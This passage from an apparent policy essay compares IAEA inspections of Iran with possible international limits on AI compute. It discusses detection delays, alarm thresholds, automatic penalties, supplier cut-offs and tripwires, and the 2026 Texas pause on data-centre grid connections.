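The IAEA can inspect and report, but only governments can make a country reverse course. The United States had already restored its sanctions before Iran's first step, so it couldn't threaten to impose them to deter the next one. It could have offered to lift them, but the two governments never agreed on terms. The UN sanctions that the deal had suspended did not return until September 2025, more than six years after Iran's first step and three months after the bombing.

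Governments also disagreed about which rules Iran had broken. Iran said its steps were a lawful response to the American withdrawal, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment. The IAEA's board of governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Years of openly reported enrichment to 60 per cent had not led to such a finding.

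After that finding, the IAEA's rules required the board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, but the board delayed this for 15 months to give Iran more chances to cooperate. France, Germany, Britain and the United States call the delay "patience and prudence" in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The board voted for referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

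Russia and China voted against the IAEA's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council, and either can veto action there. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes Security Council action as unlikely. A referral in 2006 led to a series of sanctions resolutions. Referrals can thus have very different results depending on whether the veto powers agree, which would matter for any AI treaty enforced through the same council.

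### What the bombing changed

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks damaged seven facilities that had held nuclear material. Afterwards American intelligence estimated that Iran would need nine to 12 months to build a bomb, according to a Reuters report relayed by JNS (2026). The war that began on 28 February 2026 had focused on conventional military targets, and by May it had not lengthened that estimate, according to The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

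By these estimates, the bombing therefore gained about six months, but it also made detection much harder. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists what inspectors can no longer verify, including the size of Iran's uranium stockpile and the number of centrifuges. Except for the Bushehr power plant, Iran had given inspectors no access to its declared sites and no information about them.

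Inspectors can quickly lose the chance to learn about a site. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to establish a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to the September 2025 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors planned to examine the plant the next day but cancelled when the attacks began. A year later they still didn't know exactly where it was.

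Little had changed by 13 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was asking Iran for "gradual measures" towards resuming monitoring, and Iran had ruled out regular inspections under present circumstances. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Both campaigns followed IAEA findings, although this doesn't show that the findings caused them. A government under inspection may still conclude that accurate reports make an attack on it easier, which would be a problem for any AI agreement that relied on threats of sabotage such as MAIM's.

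### Where uranium and compute differ

Uranium gives inspectors a much clearer threshold than compute does. Physics determines roughly what a bomb needs, and Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent. There is no comparable figure for the compute a dangerous AI model needs, and dozens of companies have ordinary reasons to want more compute. A government that reported a rival's new 1-gigawatt campus would probably be building a similar one itself.

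Inspectors in Iran also began with declared sites, trained staff and an agreed method of measurement. An AI agency would have to create all of these, so it would probably take longer than the IAEA did to detect and confirm a breach, and its decisions might be no faster.

Iran would also have needed further months to turn weapons-grade uranium into a working bomb, which would have given its opponents some time even after a breakout. But a developer could use a dangerous model as soon as training finished, and could copy it before anyone attacked the data centre.

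Compute should be easier to control than centrifuges, mainly because of supply. Iran made its own centrifuges, but most countries can't make advanced AI chips and need new ones every few years. Grossi said after the 2025 strikes that a country with enough knowledge and technical ability can rebuild. A country that can run a data centre, however, may still be unable to replace its chips. China is a partial exception because it makes some of its own.

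### Saving months

The earlier example can show how much different reforms would help. In the next table, capacity again grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Change to the response | Total time | Highest alarm level that works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 43% |
| Act without separate confirmation | 9 months | 50% |
| Decide and enforce in three months | 8 months | 54% |
| Confirm, then apply an automatic penalty within a month | 6 months | 63% |
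| Stop all growth as soon as the agency detects the alarm | 3 months | 79% |

An agency that can set its alarm higher will flag fewer lawful builders. If the limit were 2 million H100-equivalents at one site, an alarm at half that level would flag Colossus 2 on Epoch AI's 2026 figures, and an alarm at a third would also flag New Carlisle and Prometheus. None of the three is necessarily on its way to 2 million. A slow agency has to set its alarm lower, so it has to bother more companies than a fast one to get the same protection.

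Triggers agreed in advance save time because governments argue about the consequences before they know who will face them. An agreement might require a site that passes 40 per cent of the limit to admit inspectors within two weeks. But triggers are rigid. One may fire for a harmless site, and a badly chosen measure can miss a dangerous one, as fixed compute thresholds do when algorithms improve. Builders can also stop just below the trigger, so the first response should be mild enough to use often.

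Automatic penalties go further by removing the vote on what to do. Iran's case supports them, since the board delayed even a referral that its rules required. But they make false alarms much more expensive. Acting without a second, independent sign would save two months here, but in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate buildings it would add nearly 50 false alarms. Each one that idled a 100-megawatt site for a month would cost its owner nearly $200 million in revenue. It is probably better to make inspections automatic and put the largest penalties to a vote, unless the agency is very confident in its evidence.

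If each phase needs approval before construction starts, a slow decision delays the next building instead of letting it go up in the meantime. This may cost little if the authority can review plans while the previous phase is under construction. But a 90-day review that holds up a finished 100-megawatt building costs about $135 million at the Carnegie paper's rate. Lenders may also refuse to fund a campus whose later phases could lose approval. And unless the authority assesses the planned total, it may approve every phase for the same reasons that defenders accept small faits accomplis.

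Supplier cut-offs can be faster than any court case, because a chipmaker or its government only has to withhold the next shipment. As in the Gulf, neither can recover chips already delivered. A cut-off may also reduce the supplier's sales and push the buyer towards another source, so using one on weak evidence could destroy the leverage that makes cut-offs work.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is a small force that couldn't stop an attack but would make any attack a serious clash. Western troops in West Berlin were too few to hold the city, but the Soviet Union couldn't have seized it without fighting them. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) says tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli. They turn what would have been a small, bloodless step into a large one.

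Small steps tend to go unanswered. Altman counts 36 island seizures since 1918. Only one, in the Falklands, provoked a war, and no third party fired a shot to defend any of the victims. He warns that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea", which is a reason to doubt that announcing a compute limit would be enough.

For AI infrastructure, a tripwire could be a resident team of inspectors, or seals on halls that the owner had agreed to leave empty. Expelling the team or breaking a seal would be a single, visible act, so nobody would need to argue about whether capacity had grown too much. The response could begin that day instead of after five months of detection and confirmation.

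In June 2022, Iran removed the IAEA's cameras. Everyone could see what it had done, yet it went on enriching uranium for three years. Removing a camera doesn't endanger any soldiers, as attacking a tripwire force would, so it triggers a response only if governments have already committed themselves to one, and that commitment is the hardest part to secure.

Altman mentions other drawbacks of military tripwires that partly apply to AI campuses. Deploying a tripwire can provoke the other side, and may even be a fait accompli. Allied troops may not deter anyone, and deploying American troops may not be worth the risk. He also advises Japan that its chance to station troops on the disputed Senkaku Islands is gradually closing as China grows stronger. Inspectors would likewise be easier to place in a half-empty campus than in one that already runs a country's most valuable models. A host might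 fear that the inspectors were spies, and a seal that broke by accident could start a crisis.

### Texas stops its queue

A standstill freezes growth while an authority investigates, so the authority can take longer without the builder getting closer to the limit. Texas imposed one in 2026, though to protect its electricity and water rather than to limit AI.

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection. They could not approve any more of them until they had finished the audits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Less than a year earlier, Abbott had called Texas the centre of American AI.

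POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that requests to connect to the Texas grid had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The highest demand ERCOT had ever recorded was 91 gigawatts. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) counted more than 1,800 projects waiting. Many may never be built, and developers can ask to connect similar projects in several places. But the state could not have seen how large the total had become from any single application.

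The pause covered data centres of every size and type in ERCOT's queue. Developers would have to disclose their owners, tax breaks, water use and power sources, and the state would refuse to connect the data centres of any developer that didn't comply. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two probable exceptions: projects in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and those that rely entirely on behind-the-meter power.

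The second exception is more serious. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as the remaining workaround, and lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT. A pause meant to protect the public could therefore push builders towards the kind of on-site plants that caused the disputes in Memphis and Southaven. An AI standstill would have the same weakness if it froze grid connections but did not restrict chips and private generators.

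The order took effect much faster than ordinary regulation. A law on large electricity users that Abbott signed in June 2025 gave the commission until the end of 2026 to write the rules. Those 18 months are longer than Abilene's first phase took to build. The pause began at once, and ERCOT immediately postponed the planning study for its first batch of large projects.

That speed hurt developers. To join the study, most large projects had been required to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, ten days before the governor stopped the process. For a 1-gigawatt campus, that came to $50 million. Under draft rules, a developer that withdrew might recover only a fifth of what remained after paying the utility's costs, though the commission may raise the refund. Lenders had no end date to plan around. The delay affected honest and speculative applicants alike, as a false alarm would under an AI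 agreement.

ERCOT aimed to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*), so the planned pause was about four months. The pause stopped approvals and delayed the first study, but it didn't require owners to switch off running data centres or remove any computing capacity.

New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July, according to IBTimes UK, and Springfield, Missouri, has so far kept its moratorium in place despite a court challenge. A year would be long enough for the 11-month response in the example. But each pause applies only in the state or city that imposed it, and a developer held up in one state can take its next project to another.
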